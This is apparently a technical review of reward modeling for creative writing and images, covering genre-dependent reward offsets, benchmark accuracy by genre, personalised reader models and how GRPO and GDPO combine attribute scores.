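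When a leaderboard ranks generators by average reward, the offsets cancel if every generator answers the same prompts. They don't cancel if the generators answer different prompts, or if someone compares a generator's averages on poetry and fiction to judge which it writes better. The size of the gaps between rewards can also distort an average. In a Bradley–Terry model, a large gap means that readers choose consistently. If they agree more about thrillers than about sonnets, thrillers will count for more in the average, even if nobody thinks they matter more.

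Developers could collect the missing information by asking people to compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explored this as a way to get better annotations. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) notes that it works if one assumes that a scalar reward exists and that people's comparisons follow it. This assumption is reasonable when the prompts are rewordings of each other, but it is in dispute when one asks for a sonnet and the other for a thriller. Raters who must choose between the two will produce a common scale whether or not they had one beforehand.

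### When the prompt leaves the genre open

A user who asks for "a poem about the sea" may get sonnets and free verse in the same batch. Both answer the same prompt, so the offset c(x) is the same for both and doesn't affect which scores higher. If readers pick the free verse 60% of the time, the reward model scores it higher, and training shifts the policy towards free verse. Over many updates, the policy can end up writing mostly free verse, even though readers pick the sonnets 40% of the time.

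An obvious remedy is to judge each poem against others of its kind. Suppose that the sonnets in the batch have a mean score of 6 and the free verse a mean of 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. Subtract the mean for the form and divide by the standard deviation:

| Poem | Raw score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | 7 | (7 − 6) / 1 = 1 |
| Free verse | 5.5 | (5.5 − 4) / 1 = 1.5 |

The sonnet wins on raw scores, and the free verse wins after normalisation.

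Normalising rewards within each form still compares the forms, because it assumes that the average sonnet is as good as the average free-verse poem and that one standard deviation is worth the same in each. This is sometimes reasonable, for instance if the reward model consistently scores free verse too low. But if the policy writes better sonnets than free verse, normalisation rewards a weak free-verse poem for being better than the policy's other free verse.

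A poem's reward also depends on the rest of the batch. If the other free-verse poems improve and the mean rises to 5, the poem at 5.5 now gets 0.5, less than the sonnet, though neither poem has changed. Someone must also decide which poems belong to which form, and a prose poem could do well or badly depending on whether it is compared with other prose poems or with all unrhymed verse.

The normalised scores are still single numbers, too, so the small-improvement argument counts against them as much as against the raw scores.

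When normalised scores are used as a training signal, they add up to zero within each form. To a first approximation, the update therefore makes the better sonnets and the better free verse more likely without moving probability from one form to the other, so the policy keeps roughly the mix of forms it started with. That mix came from the earlier training data rather than from anyone's judgment about poetry, so someone should still ask whether it is a good one.

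### Accuracy from genre to genre

The best-known evidence that reward models handle genres unevenly comes from WritingPreferenceBench, the test set in *Beyond Correctness*. It contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts written by language models, in eight broad genres. Eleven trained annotators scored the texts from 0 to 3, using standards specific to each genre. A script, for example, needed believable dialogue and stage directions, while internet humour could break conventional logic on purpose. A pair entered the set if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point.

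The headline comparison, 52.7% for scalar classifiers and 81.8% for generative reward models, compares an average with a maximum. The 52.7% is the mean of four classifiers over both languages, while the 81.8% is one generative model's result in English. That model reached 73.3% in Chinese. The three generative models average about 65% together, so they still do better than the classifiers, but by about 12 points instead of 29.

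*Beyond Correctness* also reports that accuracy swings from 18.2% to 81.8% between genres, but these figures come from different models on the same genre, Chinese poetry. The accuracies for that genre are nearly all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests it has 11 pairs, although the paper states a minimum of 20 per category in each language. If so, one model got 2 pairs right and another got 9. Random guessing would get 2 or fewer right about 3% of the time. The results for reward models include 42 figures for genres that appear to have fewer than 30 pairs, so a few such extremes would turn up even if no model had trouble with a particular genre.

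The English results for two unrelated classifiers, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, are also identical to the decimal in seven of the eight genres and in the average. One row is almost certainly a copying error. Correcting it would probably change the 52.7% by only a point or two, but neither model's English results by genre are usable. The pairs are supposed to match in length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840.

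Results are more consistent across the 14 general-purpose language models tested as judges. On English scripts, 13 of them agreed with the annotators less than half the time, while on English poetry none fell below half. On Chinese scripts, 13 of the 14 scored above half, which weakens the case that the models share a misunderstanding of what makes a good script. With about 23 English script pairs and 11 Chinese ones, the difference could come from the particular texts or from the four people who annotated the English set. These results are a good reason to report accuracy separately for each genre, but the benchmark needs many more pairs per genre before anyone can say which genres a reward model misjudges.

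### When the prompt asks for an ugly picture

Images allow a sharper test, because researchers can write prompts for things most people dislike. Guo and colleagues took 300 ordinary image captions and used a language model to add two to four traits that raters usually mark down, such as harsh lighting, clashing colours or a gloomy mood, to each one. Image generators then made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. Each reward model scored both pictures against the rewritten prompt. A large vision-language model had already labelled which picture fitted that prompt better, and its labels agreed well with human ratings.

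HPSv3, the reward model whose annotators had to match professional artists' choices, gave the higher score to the picture that fit the prompt 38.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing. BLIP-L, an older model trained to match images with text, without preference data, did so 96.5% of the time. For one prompt that asked for a dim, noisy picture, HPSv3 gave 11.56 to the clean picture and 0.17 to the one that followed the prompt.

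Both pictures were scored with the same prompt, so a prompt offset can't explain this result. BLIP-L's success shows that even a small model could detect the requested traits, so HPSv3 has probably learned to give general appeal more weight than the request. The test does favour BLIP-L, because it measures how well a picture matches the text and not how good it is as an unconventional picture. Two other preference-trained models, PickScore and ImageReward, reached 85.1% and 76.2%, so the problem seems to be which preferences a model learns and how strongly, more than preference training itself.

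In a second test, Guo and colleagues generated pictures of happiness, then edited them to show anger, fear or sadness while trying to keep everything else the same. The reward models had to pick the picture that matched a prompt describing the negative emotion.

| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

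HPSv3 scored the cheerful face higher in most cases, even though the prompt asked for the opposite. The edits rule out most other explanations, such as a difference in composition or detail.

Guo and colleagues also tested human work, pairing 2,928 photographs that had deliberate blur, grain or unusual exposure with clean generated images of the same content. Even when the prompt asked for the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean image 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. The gap can't be attributed to the effect alone, because one picture is a photograph and the other has the polish of generated images. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, which would put them tenth of twelve on HPSv3's public leaderboard of image generators. That ranking is the weakest of the results, because the paintings and the leaderboard entries had different prompts, whose effects on the scores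 don't cancel.

Generators trained on such rewards show the same bias. DanceFlux is a version of the image generator Flux Dev trained further on an earlier HPS model and a text-matching score. About 64% of the time, its picture for the unconventional prompt showed no more of the requested traits than its picture for the ordinary caption. On a BLIP-based measure of emotion, it scored .27 for angry faces, compared with .51 for Flux Dev, but .61 for happy faces, compared with .50. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore followed the unconventional prompts about as often as its base model did, which fits PickScore's better result as a judge. Flux Krea, which its developers tuned to their own team's taste instead of an average, did best of the Flux models. Guo and colleagues can't say whether the narrower taste helped or whether Flux Krea started from a less aligned model.

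They answer two objections. The first is that these traits are technical flaws, not artistic choices. They reply that only low clarity could count as a flaw, and that photographers use even blur to convey motion or feeling. The second is that pleasing the majority is a sensible default. They accept this where the user hasn't asked for anything else, but argue that a default shouldn't override an explicit request. They add that people who keep getting beautified pictures may drift towards the majority taste themselves. They also note that Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image produce both conventional and unconventional images well, so following unusual requests doesn't require giving up ordinary quality. The reply is convincing for explicit requests, but it doesn't help with open prompts, since the default still decides what people get when they ask only for "a poem about the sea".

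A reward model that takes the prompt as input learns to use it only if the training pairs include works that win under one prompt and lose under another. Such pairs are rare when nearly everyone who writes a prompt wants a pleasing picture.

### More genres in the training examples

Developers can also teach genre before applying any reward, by giving the policy examples to imitate. In *Scaling Creative Writing Beyond Story-Centric Data with Attribute-Guided Genre Expansion*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 50,000 such examples in 13 genres, including rap, film scripts and game design. They combined themes from Reddit story prompts with each genre's conventions, such as a rhyme scheme for rap. Language models then wrote the requests and the responses.

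A novelty score rose with the number of genres in the training data. This score measures how many of a model's outputs are distinct after near-equivalent ones are grouped together.

| Genres in training | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.87 | 3.93 | 4.26 | 4.56 | 4.81 |

The first four genres made almost no difference, and most of the gain came with later ones. Chang and colleagues don't say whether they kept the total number of examples fixed, so some of the gain could come from having more data. The score also measures differences between outputs but not whether readers would value them. Still, if a policy can already write in many forms, later training with a reward can select from a wider range of outputs.

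The problem with common thresholds may also affect the data cleaning. A language model judge scored the responses, and the team removed those more than two standard deviations below the mean. If they used one mean for all genres, and the judge scores rap lower than stories, the filter was stricter on rap. The totals wouldn't show this, because the final collection has 3,389 examples in each of 12 genres and twice that many stories. But it would affect which rap verses remained, since those furthest from the judge's preferences would be removed first.

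## Making the reward depend on the reader

Two readers can agree that a poem is a sonnet, judge it by the same standards and still disagree about how good it is. A reward that depends only on genre gives the poem the same score for both of them. Making the reward depend on the reader too allows the scores to differ, if a model can learn each reader's taste from the few judgments most people are willing to make.

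### How far readers differ

In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each compare 100 pairs of 150-word excerpts and choose between the two in each pair. The excerpts came from novels, poems, Reddit stories and text by language models. Three people judged each pair, and their agreement was low, with an average Fleiss kappa of .14. If nobody had answered "unsure", two readers would have picked the same excerpt about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

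Careless choices would also produce low agreement, so it matters whether each reader's choices follow a pattern. *The Reader is the Metric* combines five sets of ratings, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and describes each story by 17 measured features, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and swings in sentiment. A separate model for each reader predicts which of two stories that reader rated higher, and the features it relies on most become the reader's profile. The profiles fall into two clusters. Lay readers make up most of the first, where sentence structure, vocabulary and readability matter most. Critics and professional writers make up most of the second, where the range of themes, sentence rhythm and sentiment matter more. Literature students are spread across both.

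The lay readers and the 13 experts rated different stories, so the link with expertise is weaker than it looks. A feature can help predict someone's choices only if it varies among the stories that person read. The experts mostly compared professional fiction with text by language models, so their profiles may partly describe how the two differ.

The method also sums each reader's ratings on separate attributes before modelling them, and discards tied pairs. The profiles show which features go with a reader's overall verdict, but the summing has already combined the separate kinds of merit into one scale.

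### Learning a reader from a few choices

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, treat taste as a hidden variable, z, which a model infers from choices:

1. The reader chooses between the works in a few pairs.
2. A network called an encoder turns these choices into a probability distribution over z, a list of numbers standing for the reader's taste.
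3. The reward model takes z as an input along with the work y, so the reward becomes r(y, z).
4. The chance that this reader picks y₁ over y₂ is σ(r(y₁, z) − r(y₂, z)), the Bradley–Terry formula with the reader added.

Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to predict readers' choices, with a penalty for moving z far from a common starting distribution. The method needs a record of which choices came from the same person, but no personal details. If half the readers like long answers and half like short ones, it can learn both preferences. Because z is a distribution, it also measures the remaining uncertainty about a reader's preferences, which helps in choosing the next pair to ask about.

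A written profile can serve the same purpose as z, but users can read it. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) builds one from pairs of answers that a user has already judged. A language model predicts which answer the user picked in each pair and explains why, and the method discards explanations that led to a wrong prediction. It repeats this ten times and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts some of the user's other choices. The model uses that set to write a short description of the user. The method then selects the past choices that are most useful as examples alongside the description. A language model judge uses the description and examples to compare new answers.

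Ryan and colleagues tested both methods on users who had typically judged 5 to 15 pairs. Some came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and others from PRISM, a collection of ratings that 1,500 people in 75 countries gave to short chatbot answers in 2023. The table shows how often each method predicted a user's choice when run with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
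|---|---|---|
| Language model judge, no profile | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| Variational preference learning | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| Judge with profile and examples | 61.6% | 55.2% |
| Ordinary reward model trained on pooled choices | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| The same reward model with profile and examples | 69.7% | 62.7% |

The ordinary reward model had no information about individual users, but it beat both personalized methods. Adding profiles to it made no reliable difference. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, because Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which five language model judges strongly disagreed, and the reward model was trained on thousands of other people's choices. But a developer would usually have such data too, so a personalized reward needs to beat one trained well on pooled choices. More choices per user do help. With a larger model, the profile method gained about 0.8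 points per extra choice, up to the 15 that Ryan and colleagues tested.

For fiction, the results look better. Chung and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each reader, which predicted that reader's choices 75.8% of the time after 90 judgments and about 70% after only 15. A model of the majority's choices was right 67.7% of the time. But they tested each reader's model on ten pairs at a time, after each of ten rounds of training, and reported the best result. If they picked the best round separately for each test, the figure is inflated, since the best of ten independent sets of random guesses on ten pairs would average about 74%. The real inflation is smaller because models from successive rounds are similar. It would still favour the personal models, because the majority model's test sets were about twenty times larger, so chance affected its results less. The two figures also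 measure different things, since the personal models predicted a reader's own choices and the majority model predicted the majority's.

The most direct test is to let people use a model trained on their own ratings. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu et al., 2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to compare four chatbots without knowing which was which. These were a personal model trained on everyone's ratings with a short learned code for each person, a pooled model trained on the ratings alone, a model given a written description of the person, and the unmodified model. Participants preferred the personal model's first answer 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, and the unmodified model's 22.0%. They chose the model with the written description only 17.7% of the time, largely because its answers were shorter. On a 100-point scale, the personal model led the pooled one by about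 1.5 points.

Training on people's ratings, whether personal or pooled, also made the answers more flattering and more likely to act like a friend. Participants rated answers with either trait higher, even when Kirk and colleagues controlled for length. A reward that closely follows a reader's choices will favor these traits along with the prose the reader likes.

Fiction may leave more room for personal taste than short chatbot answers do, but the data are limited. In *Rushes*, Xu, Leandro and colleagues recorded 44,226 choices by 8,167 players of interactive stories, only about five each. Simulated readers are a poor substitute. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate each participant and rank the same four conversations, it picked the person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

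### Asking for criteria instead

A reader could also say what makes a good poem. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, built a reward model that takes such criteria as input. They started from 10,794 comparisons on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), all on creative or everyday requests, with creative writing the largest category. Users had named a winner in 78.8% of the comparisons, but in a sample of 50, outside annotators found both answers acceptable more than 92% of the time.

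GPT-4o then read each pair and wrote a set of reasons why someone might prefer each answer. Each pair therefore gave two training examples with opposite winners, one for each set of reasons. Jia and colleagues sorted the reasons into two groups by meaning, and the groups didn't correspond at all to the answers users had chosen and rejected. They conclude that people have no unified preference on such requests, but that is too strong, since existing reward models matched users' choices on 60% to 69% of test pairs without any criteria.

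Given the criteria, the best models picked the matching answer about 95% of the time, compared with about 84% for GPT-4.1. The models need no past judgments from the reader. But GPT-4o wrote the criteria while looking at the test pairs, so the 95% measures how well a model can match a description to the answer it came from. Real readers state their criteria before they see the poems, and may not follow those criteria afterwards.

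Accuracy fell to about 71% when the model had to score each answer separately. Jia and colleagues explain that a criterion such as "detailed" makes sense only as a comparison. GPT-4o had also written each criterion by contrasting two answers, and a model that scores one answer at a time doesn't have the other to compare it with. A model that compares the two together doesn't need to score each one, but it can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

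People may not have criteria ready to state. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) therefore uses a guided conversation. A participant comments on a few varied examples, and a language model suggests what the participant seems to care about, along with features they might have overlooked. After the participant responds, the system asks about the example it is least sure of. The whole conversation then becomes the instructions for a language model judge.

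In the first study, 21 people decided whether a simulated apple-picker was behaving "respectfully". The judge matched their later verdicts 68% of the time after four examples each, compared with 59% without the reflective part. In the second, nine people judged dilemmas for a self-driving car, and the judge matched them 65% of the time after six examples, compared with 53% without the reflective part. The conversations averaged about 16 to 18 minutes. Neither study involved creative work, and the smaller one is only weak evidence. Several participants changed their definition of respect during the conversation, sometimes because of a feature the system had suggested. A poetry reader could learn to notice metre this way and be glad of it, but the resulting reward would partly reflect the system's suggestions.

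### Whether people know their own weights

If readers could say how much craft and originality matter to them, a developer could use their answers directly as the weights in a weighted sum. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* on 1,396 PRISM participants, who had rated the importance of seven qualities, including creativity, before rating 29,347 chatbot answers.

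Chen and colleagues first measured each quality with a feature of the text, such as variety of vocabulary for creativity. People who called a quality important gave almost no extra weight to its feature (0.09 rating points on average, which could easily be chance). When the researchers instead used other participants' opinions of how strong each chatbot was on the quality, people favoured chatbots that were strong on what they had called important, by an average of 0.93 points. Stated weights may therefore work better with attribute scores learned from human ratings than with formulas that count words. However, these opinions describe whole chatbots and may be less informative about single answers.

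Length mattered more than any other feature, although the survey had not asked about it. Longer answers got higher ratings, but people differed consistently in how much weight they gave length. If these weights follow a normal distribution, about one person in eleven would prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar answers. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight later, so Chen and colleagues learned something from concrete requests that they had not learned from people's general priorities.

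None of this personal information helped much with predicting choices. A pooled model ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly, and adding people's stated priorities changed that by between −0.23 and +0.02 percentage points. The most useful personal information added 0.13 points, while a better pooled model added 1.11. The typical participant had six conversations, which is too few to estimate individual weights. When Chen and colleagues estimated them from two random halves of a person's conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only .02.

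Chung and colleagues found much the same for creative texts. Before choosing between excerpts, readers answered 34 questions about their reading habits, favourite genres and the qualities they valued. Adding these answers to a model that used only a reader's own choices did not reliably improve it. The length of the excerpts may be part of the reason, because someone who values a gripping plot can tell little about the plot from 150 words.

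### A complete ranking for every reader

Even a perfect model of each reader would still give every reader a scalar reward. Suppose that one reader gives craft a weight of .8 and originality .2, and another does the reverse. Their scores for three of the invented poems would be:

| Poem | Craft reader | Originality reader | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the sonnet | 4.40 | 2.60 | 3.5 |
| A+, the sonnet revised | 4.44 | 2.76 | 3.6 |
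| B, free verse | 2.60 | 4.40 | 3.5 |

Both readers prefer A+ to A, but the revision doesn't change either reader's choice between the poem and B. If half the population scores poems like one reader and half like the other, and everyone picks the poem they score higher, everyone chooses A+ over A while the choice between A+ and B stays evenly split. No single set of Bradley–Terry scores could fit this pattern, but two sets, one for each group, fit it easily. Some apparent incomparability in pooled choices may therefore be disagreement between people who each have a clear ranking.

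The last column returns to the common scale. A developer who averages over readers, perhaps because the next reader is unknown, again ranks A+ above B. The average also depends on how the developer scales each reader's scores, and readers' choices alone don't determine that scaling. Poddar and colleagues found that the scale can vary widely between users and added a step to keep the rewards within bounds.

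A third reader might find A and B incomparable both before and after the revision. The small-improvement argument applies to this reader's own scores, so no scalar reward can represent that view, however many choices the model is trained on. Chung and colleagues let people answer "unsure", but their most accurate method could train only on pairs with a winner, so they excluded the "unsure" answers from its training data and from the accuracy figures.

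### Rewards with a spread

Another approach gives each work a distribution of scores, usually a mean m and a spread s. In the version that Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study, the chance of preferring work i to work j is

P(i over j) = Φ((mᵢ − mⱼ) / √(sᵢ² + sⱼ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, the means can stay apart when a vote is close, as long as the spread is wide.

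Fang and colleagues prove that choices between pairs can't determine these means and spreads. Multiplying all of them by ten leaves the probability of every choice unchanged, so a spread of 2 means nothing by itself. They therefore also ask whether each work clears two fixed standards of quality. If the standards are 4 and 6, a poem with an 84% chance of clearing the first and a 16% chance of clearing the second must have a mean of 5 and a spread of 1. A poem with chances of 69% and 31% has the same mean but a spread of 2. In their experiments, an existing reward model or a language model judge decided whether each work cleared the standards, so a single outside score set the scale.

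The extra number doesn't solve the problem of small improvements. Suppose that A and B have the same mean, that readers prefer A+ to A nine times in ten and B+, a similar revision of B, to B just as often, and that revising a poem doesn't change its spread. If A and B have equal spreads, A+ must also beat B nine times in ten. If B has a much wider spread, A+ and B are nearly even, but B+ beats A more than nine times in ten. The formula treats the scores of A and A+ as independent, although a reader who loves sonnets will probably like both.

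A spread of rewards also doesn't show which readers like what. Poddar and colleagues make this objection to distributional preference learning, an earlier method that learns a distribution of rewards across users. The method can show that readers disagree about a poem, but it can't predict whether a particular reader will like it.

As with HPSv3, a wide spread can mean either that readers disagree or that their answers are noisy. Even one person's answers can vary within a session. In Kirk and colleagues' study, people's highest-rated chatbot was also their top-ranked one in only 69% of cases, though both answers were about the same conversations. A third possibility is that a reader doesn't rank either poem above the other and, when made to choose, picks either.

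Asking the same person again helps identify disagreement, because people with firm opinions mostly repeat their answers. It is less useful for telling noise from incomparability. Someone who finds two poems incomparable may answer differently each time, which looks like noise, or repeat the first answer, which looks like a preference. An "unsure" button records some of these cases, but people also press it when they find the poems equally good or haven't read them closely.

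## Combining attribute scores into one training signal

A reward model can score a poem separately for craft and originality, but training must combine the scores into one number before each update. This is because a single number, the advantage, determines how much the update raises or lowers an output's probability. Most systems combine the scores in the reward itself, as a weighted sum, and differ mainly in how they set the weights.

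### Fixed weights learned from choices

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, replaced a picture's single score with about 60 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the main subject is prominent. A vision-language model answers most of them. If xᵢ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, the reward is

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

To learn the weights, the team used 44,000 pairs of pictures in which people had picked a favourite. They subtracted one picture's answers from the other's and fitted a logistic regression to predict the choice from the differences. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of answers in place of the hidden score. Because there were so few weights to learn, accuracy stopped improving after about 4,000 pairs.

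The weights are public, so anyone can see how the sum trades one quality against another. These are some of them:

| Question | Weight |
|---|---|
| Does the image show what the prompt describes? | 2.354 |
| Is the image not empty? | 0.583 |
| Is the image not monotonous? | 0.211 |
| Is the main subject prominent? | 0.131 |
| Are the colours not dark? | 0.077 |
| Are the colours beautiful? | 0 |

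The other weights sum to about 2.24, less than the weight for matching the prompt. A picture that matches the prompt but fails every other check would therefore outscore one that fails only the prompt check. In practice the gap is probably smaller, because a separate model, VQAScore, scores the prompt match and normally returns a probability instead of a yes or no.

Pictures with beautiful colours were somewhat more likely to win (a correlation of .115), even though beautiful colours got a weight of zero. A picture with beautiful colours also tends to be clear and well composed, and when answers overlap like this, the regression can give one a positive weight and another a negative weight, which Xu and colleagues set to zero. A weight measures what an answer adds once the others are known, so it's a poor guide to what people value. If a halo effect had made the annotators' answers move together,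 the weights would be even harder to interpret.

Splitting the score into attributes made VisionReward only slightly less accurate than a single-score model on one public test of image preferences. It matched people's choices 81.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for HPSv2. On the VisionReward team's own test, it scored 59.5%, compared with 57.6% for the best single-score model. But VisionReward applies the same weights to every prompt, so a picture loses 0.077 for dark colours even when someone has asked for a night scene.

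### Weights that change with the prompt

ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, chooses new weights for each prompt. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the prompt and the answer, and a linear layer predicts 19 scores, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity.
2. The system subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each score, chosen so that the result no longer correlates with verbosity. Most of the 19 scores had favoured long answers.
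3. A small gating network reads only the prompt and produces 19 weights, none negative, which add up to 1.
4. The reward is the weighted sum of the corrected scores.

The gating network learns from pairs of answers, using the Bradley–Terry loss. It can put more weight on safety when a prompt invites dangerous advice, and more on correctness when the prompt is a maths question. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it was built on. Some of the gain may come from the additional ratings and pairs it learned from.

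For creative work, such a gate could give more weight to craft when someone asks for a sonnet and to originality when someone asks for an experiment, which makes the reward conditional. But the weights are still fixed for any given prompt, and any set of weights would rank the sonnet and the free verse from the four-poem example against each other.

*VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats the weights as hidden variables. One network infers a distribution over weights from the prompt, another infers features of the answer, such as its coherence, and a third combines both into a single reward. To tie the weights to named attributes, training uses the winning answer's scores. If that answer scored high on honesty, the method treats this as a sign that honesty mattered for the prompt, although the answer may have won for another reason.

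VRM predicted 92.4% of choices in a cleaned-up set of AI-labelled comparisons, compared with 89.0% for an ordinary reward model. Accuracy barely changed when Liu and colleagues removed the link to named attributes, and they conclude that the link's main benefit is interpretability. High accuracy therefore doesn't ensure that a model keeps craft and originality distinct, because it can predict choices about as well with weights that correspond to neither.

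Rubrics give each prompt its own list of criteria, each with a weight. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, describe the usual formula, in which h_k is 1 if the output meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't:

r = (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_K h_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

The number of criteria for each quality acts as a second set of weights. Suppose a poetry rubric has four equally weighted criteria: the metre holds, the images fit together, the ending is earned and the central idea is new. A well-made but conventional poem gets .75 and a rough poem with a new idea gets .25. Craft counts three times as much as originality because criteria for craft are easier to write, even though nobody chose that ratio.

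### What GRPO does to the total

GRPO takes a group of outputs for one prompt and turns each total reward rᵢ into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) showed that GRPO's normalization can discard information contained in the total reward. In its example, two outputs are each scored on two rewards worth 0 or 1, so an output's total is 0, 1 or 2. Totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.707 and 0.707. Totals of 1 and 2 give the same advantages, and so do totals of 0 and 2, because the gap and the standard deviation both double. With only two outputs, the advantages therefore show which output scored higher but not by how much.

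GDPO instead normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results. An output that scores higher on one reward and ties on the other gets an advantage of 0.707, while one that scores higher on both gets 1.414. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. This doesn't change the order of outputs within a group.

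GDPO still gives two outputs the same advantage when one earns only the first reward and the other earns only the second, because each gets 0.707 − 0.707 = 0. The advantages are also zero for three outputs with first rewards of (1, 1, 0) and second rewards of (0, 0, 1), although Liu and colleagues write that they wouldn't be. Each output's second reward is one minus its first, so the normalised values cancel exactly. With two equally weighted rewards, this happens whenever all the outputs have the same total reward.

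GDPO improved training on tool use, mathematics and code. For a small model learning to call software tools, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% and 76.3%, respectively. A model trained to solve maths problems within a length limit scored 29.4% on the AIME competition with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. It had scored 29.8% before this training, so GDPO shortened the answers with little of the accuracy loss that GRPO caused. None of these tasks is creative, and most of the rewards are based on answers that can be checked.

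Image captions are somewhat closer to creative writing. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) separately normalises three graded rewards: how much of a caption is correct, how much of a reference caption it covers, and how well it reads. The paper's 3-billion-parameter model improved on all three kinds of caption test, while a rival model trained for usefulness improved more on usefulness but declined in comparisons of overall quality.

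### The four poems under both methods

The equal-weight scores of poems A to D are 3.5, 3.5, 3 and 2. The table gives their advantages, with GDPO's before the batch step. (The standard deviations here divide by the number of poems. The GDPO example above divides by one less, which only rescales the results.)

| Poem | Craft, normalised | Originality, normalised | GDPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
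| A, a sonnet | 1.633 | −0.816 | 0.816 | 0.816 |
| B, free verse | −0.816 | 1.633 | 0.816 | 0.816 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.816 | −0.816 | −1.633 | −1.633 |

Both methods give A and B the same advantage. Ye and colleagues prove that GRPO's advantage depends on an output's scores only through their total, while GDPO's can also depend on how that total is split between the attributes. The two methods agree here because craft and originality happen to vary equally among these four poems.

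If poem D's originality drops from 2 to 1 and no other score changes, A and B still tie under GRPO, but under GDPO A gets 1.13 and B gets 0.70. Originality now varies more across the group, so GDPO divides it by a larger number, and a point of originality is worth less than a point of craft. The sonnet (A) gets a higher value than the free verse (B) because D became less original. GDPO can therefore separate poems that GRPO would tie, but the gap comes from the spread of scores in the group, not from a judgment about the two poems.

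Replacing A with A+ puts the sonnet ahead, 0.91 to 0.75 with GRPO and 0.92 to 0.83 with GDPO. A reader who prefers A+ to A but doesn't rank either sonnet against B would disagree with both methods.

### How much variety one number allows

A tie in the reward doesn't have to destroy variety, because the policy can write sonnets on some occasions and free verse on others. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best possible policy gives each output a probability proportional to

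(its probability under the starting model) × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write each of the four poems and β is 1. The trained policy then writes A and B about 35% of the time each, C 21% and D 8%. It still writes poems with each kind of merit and rarely writes the weak one, and nobody has to decide whether A and B are equal or incomparable. If the aim is only to keep producing good poems of different kinds, a scalar reward with a moderate penalty may be enough, and it's much simpler than the alternatives.

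The weakness is that the balance depends on near-exact ties. A+ scores 0.1 more than B, so if the starting model is equally likely to write either, the trained policy favours A+ by exp(0.1/β) to 1:

| β | A+ to B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 |

With a weak penalty, training almost eliminates the free verse if the sonnet has just one fresher image. An error of 0.1 in the reward model would have the same effect, and learned scores contain much larger errors. Developers choose the penalty weight β to keep training stable and effective, not to decide how strongly a 0.1 difference in score should favor one poem over another.

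The original sonnet and the free verse have the same score, so no value of β can make the improved sonnet replace the original almost every time but appear only about as often as the free verse. Training also preserves the relative frequency of poems with equal scores. If the starting model wrote nine sonnets for every free-verse poem of equal score, the trained policy would too.

### Minimum standards and conditions

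A weighted sum lets a high score on one attribute make up for a low score on another. Sometimes that is wrong, since a 40-line poem won't fit a 14-line space however original it is. One remedy is to set a minimum score for each attribute and reward only outputs that meet every minimum.

Minimum scores are risky for qualities that good works can lack. If the four poems must score at least 3 for both craft and originality, only C passes. The sonnet fails on originality and the free verse fails on craft, so training would favour C, which is middling on both, over two poems that each have a real strength.

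Another option is to count one reward only when the output has earned another. Liu and colleagues tried this after changing the weights hadn't worked well. Their model learned to write short answers much more easily than correct ones, and halving the weight on length made little difference. The limit clearly loosened only when they cut the weight to a quarter. When they counted length only for correct answers, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO scored 57.7% on AIME, compared with 53.1% when length always counted and 55.4% before this training. However, the share of its answers that ran over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Creative rewards may have a similar imbalance, since a model can probably learn to rhyme or stay short more easily than to produce a new idea.

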